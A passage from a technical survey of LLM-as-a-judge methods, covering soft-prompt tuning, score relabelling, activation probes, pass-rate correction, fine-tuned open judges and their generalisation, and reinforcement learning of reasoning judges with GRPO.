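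The toxicity vectors also improved all four judges on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups with no shopping dialogue. With the short rubric alone, three of the four judges had negative alphas. With the vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B reached 0.619 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.410. The vectors had therefore captured more than patterns specific to one dataset. Part of the improvement may simply come from the vectors indicating which end of the scale is which, and a test with the longer guideline would have helped to settle that.

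**Choice of starting point.** Training can start from random vectors or from the vectors of a short instruction. The headline results use whichever start did better on the test set, which slightly favours the soft prompt. If both starts were equally good, taking the better of two runs would raise alpha by about 0.56 of its standard deviation between training runs, which is less than 0.01 for Qwen 3.5 9B and up to 0.05 for Llama 3.2 1B. This bias is trivial compared with the gains over the short rubric, but it could matter in a close comparison with the guideline.

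### A reversed scale

Llama 3.1 8B's alpha on toxicity was −0.539 partly because its scores ran in the wrong direction. When Janusko and colleagues flipped the scores, so that 1 became 5 and 2 became 4, alpha rose to 0.391. Flipping adds no information about the answers, so the original scores must already have separated polite answers from toxic ones to some extent.

The rubric's wording probably caused this mistake. It defines a toxicity score from 1 to 5 on which 1 is the most toxic, although readers would normally take a high toxicity score to mean more toxicity. In the annotators' guideline, 1 is worst and 5 is best, and the criterion is whether the language is polite. A team that looked only at agreement might have discarded this judge, even though clarifying the rubric or reversing the scores by subtraction would have recovered much of its value.

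### Relabelling the scores

Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, developed a general version of this repair at Amazon. It needs only the judge's labels and some human labels for the same answers, so it works with models behind an API. (The contextual calibration described earlier needs token probabilities.) Each label becomes a row of zeros with a single 1. The judge's rows form a matrix Z, the human rows form a matrix Y, and the program finds the matrix W that best turns one into the other:

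W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

The constant λ is one millionth and only prevents division by zero. The rest is a table that shows, for each judge label, the share of answers with that label that people gave each human label. The program then replaces every judge label with the human label that most often goes with it.

One of the 29 test tasks was to classify a chatbot's replies to medical questions. A nurse had labelled many of them "not medical", while the judges tended to choose "non-serious". The program learned to replace "non-serious" with "not medical", and accuracy rose from 6–11% to 68–80%. One or two human labels per category were enough for most of that gain.

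The study reports an average relative improvement of 142%, but a few very low baselines inflate this figure. For Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the three judges, accuracy rose by 10.4 points on average and by 4.9 points on the median task. Three tasks gained between 45 and 75 points, and six of the 29 tasks did not improve.

Putting examples in the prompt had a much smaller effect. With one example for each label, average accuracy rose by 0.8 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B, but fell by 1.4 for Llama 3 70B. Van den Burg and colleagues chose examples on which the annotators agreed, so their prompts may have lacked borderline cases, which would have been the most informative. Relabelling still worked when the prompt contained examples, which suggests that the examples had not corrected how the judges used the labels.

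After relabelling, a judge can have high accuracy even if its scores no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. On the fluency of news summaries in SummEval, relabelling raised the three judges' accuracy from 3–5% to 79.7–80.2%. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that the median expert rating was 5 for 86% of these summaries. The program had probably learned to turn nearly every score into a 5, which matches most human labels but identifies none of the badly written summaries. Relabelling can merge or reorder a judge's scores, but it cannot separate two answers that received the same score.

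### Using the judge's probabilities and activations

Even when a judge gives two answers the same score, its probabilities may differ, and so may the activations it computes them from. Activations are the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. A probe is a small statistical model that uses these numbers to predict the score a human would give, without changing the judge.

Haldar and colleagues measured how much each source adds. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B graded 1,600 SummEval summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted each correction on the expert ratings of 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320. For fluency, alpha with the experts was:

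| Source of the score | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own score | −0.419 | −0.106 |
| The same score, remapped to the experts' scale | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| The probabilities of all five scores | 0.380 | 0.392 |
| Activations just before the score | 0.558 | 0.600 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting how the judges used the scale, since they had scored fluency lower than the experts did. The last step, from probabilities to activations, added about 0.2, which is the evidence that the model computes something its score leaves out. The probe in the table used a few dozen selected features of the activations, but a probe fitted to the full activations did about as well.

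Across all four criteria, the probes beat the judges' own scores in seven of eight cases, though both differences for relevance were small enough to be due to chance. Remapping the score reduced agreement in five of the six comparisons outside fluency. For Qwen 3.5 on relevance, alpha dropped from 0.521 to 0.301. Relabelling may have looked so much better in the Amazon study because van den Burg and colleagues used accuracy, which, unlike alpha, rewards giving everything the most common label.

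A better prompt might have closed some of the gap on fluency. Under the rubric, the judges had to look for formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case, so the judges may have penalized the lower case while the experts ignored it. The probes also learned from 1,280 expert ratings. A successful probe doesn't prove that the judge uses the same information when it picks a score.

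Where token probabilities are available, the expected score described earlier is easier to try. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared it with probes on ten sets of answer pairs. With Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, ordinary scores from 1 to 10 picked the better answer 74% of the time. The expected score, which needs no training, and the best probe both reached 80%. Probes did worse at predicting ratings of single answers, with an average correlation of about 0.47 against 0.59 for ordinary scores. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on pairs pushed the probes' outputs towards the extremes.

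Probes were more useful where the probabilities were misleading. For Qwen3 14B, accuracy on pairs was 74% with ordinary scores, 64% with expected scores and 78% with a probe. Human labels may not be necessary, since probes trained without them beat prompted grading in all but one test case in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025).

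Another method changes the judge's activations while it runs. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this to stop Llama 3.1 8B from favouring its own summaries. They computed a steering vector, such as the average difference between activations in unbiased and biased verdicts, and added it at one layer. Three other models supplied the reference verdicts. The best vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified preferences for the judge's own text, compared with 49% for fine-tuning on preference pairs and none for a written reminder about the bias.

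The vectors that achieved 97% also reversed 47% to 93% of the justified preferences, while fine-tuning reversed only 11%. The vectors seem to have pushed the judge against its own text whether or not that text was better. The written reminder reportedly reversed every justified preference and no unjustified ones, which is hard to believe. Steering vectors may be a quick way to shift a bias, but this experiment gives little reason to think they help a judge tell better text from worse.

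### Correcting a pass rate

Often only the overall result needs to be accurate, not each verdict. For example, a team comparing two versions of a chatbot may only want the share of good answers from each. It can then leave the individual verdicts as they are and correct those shares.

The equation from the first section can be rearranged to do this. Let t be the true pass rate, o the observed one, T the judge's true acceptance rate and F its false acceptance rate. Then:

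o = t × T + (1 − t) × F = F + t × (T − F)

t = (o − F) / (T − F)

The judge in the first section accepted 95% of good answers, 40% of bad ones and 73% overall. The corrected rate is (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 60%, which is the true rate. The better model's observed rate of 84% becomes 0.44 / 0.55 = 80%, so the correction restores the gap between the two models from 11 points to 20. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes T is greater than F, meaning that the judge does better than guessing.

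The formula corrects the average using the expected number of errors of each kind, but it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. Of the 73 answers that this judge accepted, 57 were good and 16 were bad. Someone who knows both error rates can work out that an accepted answer has a 78% chance of being good and a rejected one has an 11% chance, so the best guess for each answer is still the judge's original verdict. A corrected pass rate therefore doesn't help a team filter training data or find the answers that need fixing.

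*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 others. The study used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. If the model judged 10% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be (0.100 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032) = 8.1%. An observed rate of 3% would become slightly negative, because false acceptances alone could have produced it.

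The rates T and F come from a limited number of human labels, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate standard error:

√[ o(1 − o)/n + t² × T(1 − T)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ ] / (T − F)

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers that people labelled. Suppose we estimate the two rates from the 60 good and 40 bad answers in the first section, and the judge grades so many others that the first term is negligible. The standard error is then 6.4 points. If those 100 answers are a random sample of the chatbot's output, the human pass rate alone has a standard error of 4.9 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

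This happens with real judges too. Lee and colleagues tested seven of them on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. None was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise than the human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction also helps when a team evaluates a new version of its chatbot, because the old human pass rate is then out of date but T and F may still hold.

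T and F may also differ between the models being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a bad case in which Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same T and F for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

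Using the same rates for both models had to go wrong, because F then cancels out of the comparison and the correction only divides the observed gap by T − F, here about 0.38. This can enlarge a gap but never reverse it. The judge was in fact much worse at grading Gemma, with a T − F of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate rates removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful, from −64 to +53 points.

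A different estimator, PPI++, correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points. For each model, it starts with the human pass rate on the labelled answers and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. The fraction is smaller when the judge is worse, so a poor judge distorts the estimate less. However, PPI++ needs separate human labels for each model.

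Correcting a judge's scores helps little when the judge reports no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that looked for faults in AI agents handling transactions and recognized only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. If such a judge catches 20% of faults and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 2% means a true rate of 10%, but a reported rate of 0% stays at 0% after correction. The paper concludes that a zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. This is correct if the judge always misses some kinds of fault, which only people checking the outputs it passed can discover. If the judge instead has a 20% chance of catching each fault, the conclusion is too strong, because no alarms in 1,000 outputs would put the true rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

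## Fine-tuning on graded examples and preference pairs

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on examples of good grading. Unlike soft prompts and score corrections, it changes the model's weights. A fine-tuned judge can be small and cheap to run, and its owner decides when it changes. Researchers disagree mainly about how well it grades when the answers, questions or criteria were not in its training data.

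### Making the training data

A training example for a judge contains a question, one or more answers, the correct verdict and usually an explanation. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, started from questions with known solutions, so they needed no human graders. Several models answered each question 20 times. A program checked the final answers against the solution, then paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. If the two answers had come from different models, the judge could have learned to recognise the better model's style instead of checking the reasoning.

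The correct verdict for each pair is known from the start, but the judge also needs explanations to imitate. Singh and colleagues got these from a teacher model, GPT-4o, which graded each pair several times, writing an explanation and a verdict each time. They sorted the evaluations into right and wrong by their verdicts, and dropped every pair that did not have at least one right and one wrong evaluation.

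Sorting by verdict does not check the explanations, so when GPT-4o chooses the right answer for a bad reason, the judge learns the bad reason. The method also favours questions of medium difficulty, because a question that the model always or never solves yields no pair.

For open-ended tasks, no program can determine the correct verdict, so developers use human votes or the verdicts of a stronger model. Using a model is cheaper, but the new judge also learns the stronger model's mistakes.

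### The two losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to reproduce the correct evaluations token by token. It has the same loss as soft-prompt training, but adjusts the model's weights instead of added vectors:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt containing the question and answers, and y is a correct evaluation. If the explanation has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict supplies only one of the 201 terms. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, therefore removed the explanation from a fixed share of their examples, so that the model learns only the verdict from those examples.

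SFT never shows the judge a wrong evaluation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs, which here means two evaluations of the same material: y⁺ with the right verdict and y⁻ with the wrong one. The loss is:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

p₀ is the model before training, p is the model during training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose training makes the right evaluation twice as likely and the wrong one a tenth as likely. The bracket becomes log 2 + log 10 = 3.0. With β = 0.1, the value that Singh and colleagues mostly used, the loss falls to 0.55. With β = 1 it would fall to 0.05, and the judge would have little left to gain from further change. A larger β therefore keeps the judge closer to the original model.

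Singh and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and the sum of the two losses on the same pairs of mathematics answers. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. On new problems, the scores were:

| Base model | No fine-tuning | SFT | DPO | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 42.2% | 40.9% | 59.3% |
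| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 43.9% | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38.0% | 47.7% | 69.7% | 71.1% |

Moving a pass mark cannot produce these gains, because every pair contains one right and one wrong answer. The judges either became better at telling the answers apart or depended less on their order. The combined loss may have worked best because DPO rewards only the gap between the two evaluations. Its loss can fall even when both evaluations become less likely, as long as the wrong one's likelihood falls further. The SFT term counters this by penalizing low likelihood for the correct evaluation.

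### LoRA

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the model's matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With rank r = 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. B starts at zero, so the judge initially behaves exactly like the original model. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. LoRA works with either loss, and the adapters are small enough to store one per set of criteria, as with soft prompts.

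*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a typical recipe. It trains a separate adapter for each rubric, using a collection of 5,683 labels, with ranks from 16 to 64 and α equal to twice the rank. It trains for two to six epochs and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples.

### The first open judges

Developers began releasing fine-tuned judges in 2023, when the obvious alternative was to pay for GPT-4. They trained the early ones mostly on grades from OpenAI models.

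| Judge | Base model | Training material | Verdicts from | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA | Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, answers by 5 models | GPT-3.5 | Pairwise |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | Mixed instruction sets, answers by 11 models | GPT-4 | Pairwise |
| Auto-J | Llama 2 | Existing preference datasets | People | Both |
| Prometheus | Llama 2 | Questions, answers and thousands of criteria by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Pointwise |

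Prometheus takes a user's rubric and a reference answer. Prometheus 2 followed in 2024 and handles both single scores and comparisons. Its developers trained one model on each format, then merged the two models' weights. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports that Prometheus's developers found it comparable to GPT-4 when it had both a rubric and a reference answer. The other three judges also reached the level of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on their developers' own test sets.

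### Outside their own tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) ran the four judges in the table below on one another's tests. The first two columns give accuracy, the third gives agreement when the judge sees both orders, and the last gives the correlation with the correct scores. To compare answers, Prometheus scored each one separately.

| | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
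|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | GPT-4 | People | People | GPT-4 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges can beat GPT-4 on the kind of test they were trained for but fall behind it on others. The second claim is clear from the table. The evidence for the first comes mainly from Prometheus, since JudgeLM beat GPT-4 only on F1, by 0.14 points. An earlier version of GPT-4 had also written the labels for both judges' tests, so judges trained on its verdicts had an advantage in reproducing them. GPT-4 beat every fine-tuned judge on the two tests with human labels.

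The gap widened on less familiar material. On MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, the four judges reached 49–55% accuracy, compared with 67% for GPT-4. On LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs, the four judges did worse than guessing.

Adding new criteria to the prompt often did not help. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J to look for toxicity, it classified 87.4% of a set of user conversations correctly, compared with 87.7% under its ordinary prompt. Prometheus did worse with the toxicity prompt (77.1% against 81.2%), while GPT-4 reached 94.5%. In one large exception, which the paper does not discuss, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's score on a comparison of safe and unsafe answers from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J retained some ability to follow instructions.

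Huang and colleagues also asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before giving a verdict, but both kept to the output format they had learned. Adding examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. The same change lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 11 points, so JudgeLM's drop is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it would be on its own.

### The DeBERTa comparison

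From these results, Huang and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned judge is a task-specific classifier, a model that has learned to sort one kind of input into fixed categories. To test this, they trained three new judges on each of the four training sets. Two were versions of Vicuna 7B, one that writes its verdict as text and one with a new output layer that can only choose a label or score. The third was DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of Vicuna's size and cannot write text.

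| | Vicuna, writing | Vicuna, classifying | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM test, accuracy | 82.4% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| PandaLM test, accuracy | 72.4% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Auto-J test, agreement | 47.6% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| Prometheus test, correlation | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

DeBERTa nearly matched Vicuna on three tests. It did poorly on the fourth, possibly because many of Auto-J's examples exceed its limit of 512 tokens. On the Prometheus test, the three judges' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but only at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

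The comparison shows that a small classifier can learn almost everything needed to score well on these tests, so a high score is no evidence that the larger judge understands the criteria. The comparison does not show that fine-tuning must destroy the larger judge's other abilities. The evidence for that is the judges' failure to respond to new prompts, but all four had learned from a narrow range of tasks and prompt templates.

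These judges can still be useful on material similar to their training data. Huang and colleagues kept JudgeLM's grades for the half of the cases where it was most confident and sent the rest to GPT-4. This combination averaged 77.5% accuracy over four tests, compared with 69.7% for JudgeLM alone and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone.

### Custom criteria in a 2026 test

Prometheus 2 should have been less vulnerable to this criticism, since its developers trained it to grade with rubrics that users write. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* compared Prometheus 2 and four safety filters with Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model given a short prompt. The tasks included spotting personal information, malicious code and text that could damage a brand.

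All five specialised models had lower average F1 scores than Qwen. Prometheus 2 beat it only on personal information. The two versions of ShieldGemma, Google's filter, did about as well as random guessing. Granite 3 Guardian, IBM's filter, was the best of the five and beat Qwen in four of the six categories that match its purpose.

The comparison put Prometheus 2 at a disadvantage, because it had no reference answers and had to give a yes-or-no verdict, although its training used scores. The filters were not designed to follow new instructions. But a user with custom criteria faces the same conditions, and the ordinary chat model was the better choice under them. One person labelled all 534 items, and some categories had only a few dozen.

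### Training on many tasks

Newer judges learn from far more varied data and perform much better. Xu and colleagues collected 2.5 million examples for a family of judges called FARE. The examples cover comparisons, single scores, finding the first wrong step in a solution, and checking an answer with or without a reference. To make examples about software tools, a program inserted mistakes, such as an extra argument, into correct tool calls.

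FARE trains a model on its own evaluations instead of a teacher's. The model writes four evaluations for each example, and a program keeps one that reached the correct verdict. If none did, the program drops the example. The model then trains on the kept evaluations with the SFT loss, and the process repeats on the next batch. Because the explanations are in the model's own style, this avoids the mismatch between a teacher's writing and the model's.

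FARE-20B starts from gpt-oss-20B, an open model by OpenAI that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. Xu and colleagues compared both with GPT-5, then OpenAI's strongest model:

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (first wrong step in mathematics) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| When2Call (use of software tools) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| VerifyBench-Hard (answers checked against a reference) | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |
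| RM-Bench (subtle errors and differences in style) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| JudgeBench (difficult pairs with one correct answer) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |

This is strong evidence for fine-tuning, because a small open judge equalled a frontier model on two tasks and handled several formats, which Huang and colleagues' judges could not. The gains were largest in step-by-step mathematics and tool use, where the training data most resembled the test. On JudgeBench, where the judge must work out for itself which answer is correct, FARE-20B gained five points but remained 20 points behind GPT-5.

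Training FARE-20B on 15,000 more pairs raised its accuracy at judging the quality of software tests by another 10.5 points. It also overtook gpt-oss-120B, a model six times its size, on average across three coding tasks.

Other projects report similar success. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* describes judges trained with DPO on 680,000 examples. The smallest judge, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on pairwise benchmarks. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* describes a judge trained with SFT and then DPO, using varied prompt templates. It reports that the model's general abilities improved, which contradicts the idea that training a judge necessarily narrows it.

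Some results reported for fine-tuned judges call for caution. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter judge, trained with the combined loss, beat GPT-4o mini overall on 11 benchmarks outside its training distribution. But Xu and colleagues measured its score on JudgeBench at 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Together AI, a company that sells fine-tuning, reports 62.63% on RewardBench 2 for a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120B and 61.62% for GPT-5.2, but it had trained its judge on preference data from the same benchmark. Both percentages fit a test of 99 questions, or a multiple of 99, so the lead may be as small as one answer.

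### Classifiers that are not task-specific

A classifier can handle more than one task. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 "decision models", which answer yes-or-no, multiple-choice or scoring questions about a text by returning probabilities directly, without generating any text. Five of them did not differ to a statistically significant degree from GPT-5.6, run without reasoning, on any of five benchmarks. The best scored 84.6% on JudgeBench, averaged over both orders of the two responses, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.6.

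Kev-4B was the least accurate of the 14, but it is the most informative because its training data are public. It consists of a LoRA adapter and a small output layer on Qwen3.5 4B. Its data include general classification tasks, rules and consumer complaints, but no human preferences between answers. When Subramanian replaced one general question with a checklist of specific ones, Kev-4B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 71.8% to 81.1%. Unlike the judges of 2023, it benefited from more specific criteria, apparently because it was trained on many different questions.

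Skipping the written reasoning lowered accuracy on difficult problems. Kev-4B reached 68.3% on JudgeBench with a checklist, while the ordinary Qwen3.5 4B reached 84.0% when it reasoned first. Reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B. When GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer for each question, Kev-4B reached 88.0% and eleven of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, close to the 93.1% of GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

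### Shelf life

Even a well-trained judge may become less accurate as the models it grades improve. To test this, Singh and colleagues divided the models that wrote the answers into two groups. The weak models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17–26% of a set of competition mathematics problems in a single attempt. The strong models, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42–50%. They trained judges on each group's answers, using the three base models and three losses described above. Each training set had 70,000 examples, and each test had 2,500 pairs.

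They define future-proofing as a difference in accuracy for a judge trained on weak models' answers:

future-proofing = accuracy on strong models' answers − accuracy on weak models' answers

For Mistral Small 24B with DPO, the results on new problems were:

| Training | Weak models' answers | Strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.75% | 38.03% |
| Weak models' answers | 68.56% | 65.36% |
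| Strong models' answers | 66.30% | 69.73% |
| Weak, then strong | 66.83% | 66.08% |

Its future-proofing is 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20 points. Future-proofing was negative for all nine combinations of base model and loss, ranging from −0.9 to −6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges struggle with newer models' answers.

But the same model lost 2.72 points before any fine-tuning. Across all three base models, the average drop was 3.5 points without training and 3.6 points with it. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from strong models' mistakes being harder to spot. (The untrained judges were not far above guessing, so they also had less accuracy to lose.)

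Retraining gives better evidence of ageing because it compares two judges on the same answers. Training Mistral on strong models' answers raised its accuracy on such answers by 4.37 points, from 65.36% to 69.73%. The paper's discussion gives this gain as 7.6 points, but its results table lists that figure for Ministral 8B with the combined loss. All nine combinations of model and loss improved, by 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the other two losses.

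On average, the retrained judges' accuracy rose by about 4 points on answers from newer, strong models and fell by about 1 point on answers from older, weak models. The changes on the weak models' answers ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points. A team that has to grade both old and new models can usually replace its old judge with a retrained one.

Continuing to train the old judge on strong models' answers takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO. In their table, the updated Mistral judge scored 66.08% on strong models' answers, only 0.7 points more than before the update and 3.7 points less than the judge trained from scratch. Updated judges built on the other two base models also scored about 4 points less than those trained from scratch. These results contradict the paper's claim that updating removes most of the advantage of training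 from scratch for Ministral and Mistral.

New questions lowered scores more than new answers did. The Mistral judge trained on strong models' answers scored 79.12% on new answers to questions from its training set and 69.73% on new questions. Without fine-tuning, no base model's scores on the two sets of questions differed by more than 1.7 points, so the training is responsible for the gap. A team that uses the same test questions every month can benefit by training its judge on them. Testing how the judge handles new questions requires keeping whole questions out of the training set, not only particular answers.

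All of these effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Future-proofing scores ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4. The losses are also small compared with the benefit of fine-tuning. The Mistral judge trained only on weak models' answers was 27 points more accurate on strong models' answers than the same model without fine-tuning.

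### Near-perfect accuracy from the wrong cue

Keeping whole questions apart does not help if the same accidental clue appears throughout the dataset. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such a clue in a benchmark in which judges identify the step that caused an AI agent to fail. The benchmark's developers had inserted one error into each run of an agent that plays text games. The agent normally wrote down its reasoning at every step, but the records contained no reasoning after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore gave the right answer in 310 of 311 runs.

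Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, twice each on these runs. Each of the four resulting judges scored between 99.7% and 100% on tasks left out of its training, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 58.8%.

They then filled the empty steps after each error with plausible reasoning about the task, leaving the error where it was. The small judges lost 97.7 and 99.0 points, and the larger ones lost 35.7 and 30.9. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. The larger Qwen model had lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, so the added text was not especially confusing.

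At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to the new last step with reasoning, so the judges had not simply learned to name that step. Their wrong answers did all fall after the error, however. Xu and Gao also ran two controls on one judge of each size. In one, they added a generic sentence to every step before the error, which left the end of the reasoning in place. In the other, they reworded the faulty step. Neither change reduced accuracy, which strengthens the case that the judges relied on where the reasoning stopped.

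The experiment covers one agent and one way of inserting errors, and the larger judges kept about two thirds of their accuracy. But its method is easy to reuse. A developer can look for a simple rule that predicts the labels, change the feature the rule depends on without changing the correct verdict, and see whether the judge's accuracy holds. For a judge trained on pairs of answers, that feature might be a phrase that appears mostly in the wrong ones.

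## Training judges to reason by reinforcement learning

The fine-tuned judges in the previous section learned by imitating explanations, which usually came from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the judge writes its own reasoning, and training rewards it when its verdict is correct. Singh and colleagues point out that the developer needs only the material to grade and the correct verdicts.

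### The training loop

For a judge that compares two answers, one round of training works like this:

1. The program shows the judge a question and two answers. The developer already knows which answer is better.
2. The judge evaluates the pair several times, each time writing its reasoning and then a verdict. The evaluations differ because the model samples its tokens at random.
3. The program extracts each verdict and compares it with the known one. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong verdict earns 0.
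4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that evaluations with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The updated judge then evaluates new pairs. DPO usually uses a fixed set of evaluations, but here the judge writes new ones as it changes, so training always targets its current mistakes.

Most of these judges use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each evaluation with the others of the same pair. The advantage of evaluation j is:

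Aⱼ = (rⱼ − μ) / σ

Here rⱼ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the judge writes four evaluations and only the first reaches the right verdict. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first evaluation's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If three are right and one is wrong, the right ones get 0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the pair, so training depends on pairs that the current judge gets right only some of the time.

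The program then maximises this quantity, averaged over the group:

min( ρⱼ Aⱼ, clip(ρⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aⱼ )

ρⱼ is the evaluation's probability under the updated judge divided by its probability before the update, and "clip" keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making the first evaluation more likely helps only until it is 20% more likely than before. A separate penalty keeps the judge close to the model it started from.

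Some developers give wrong verdicts a reward of −1 instead of 0. This makes no difference under GRPO if only the verdict is rewarded, because rewards of 1, −1, −1, −1 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0.

### Rewarding only verdicts that hold in both orders

The ordinary reward does little to discourage position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one of the two orders, so it earns an average reward of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

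Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and added a stricter reward, given only if the judge picked the better answer both times. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 0, and random guessing averages 0.25. A judge that is right 80% of the time in each order, independently, averages 0.64. Picking the worse answer in both orders also gets 0, even though the verdicts are consistent.

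This did not eliminate position bias. On PPE Correctness, a set of answer pairs from mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tests, the trained judges changed their verdict on 14.5% to 21.9% of pairs when the answers were presented in the opposite order.

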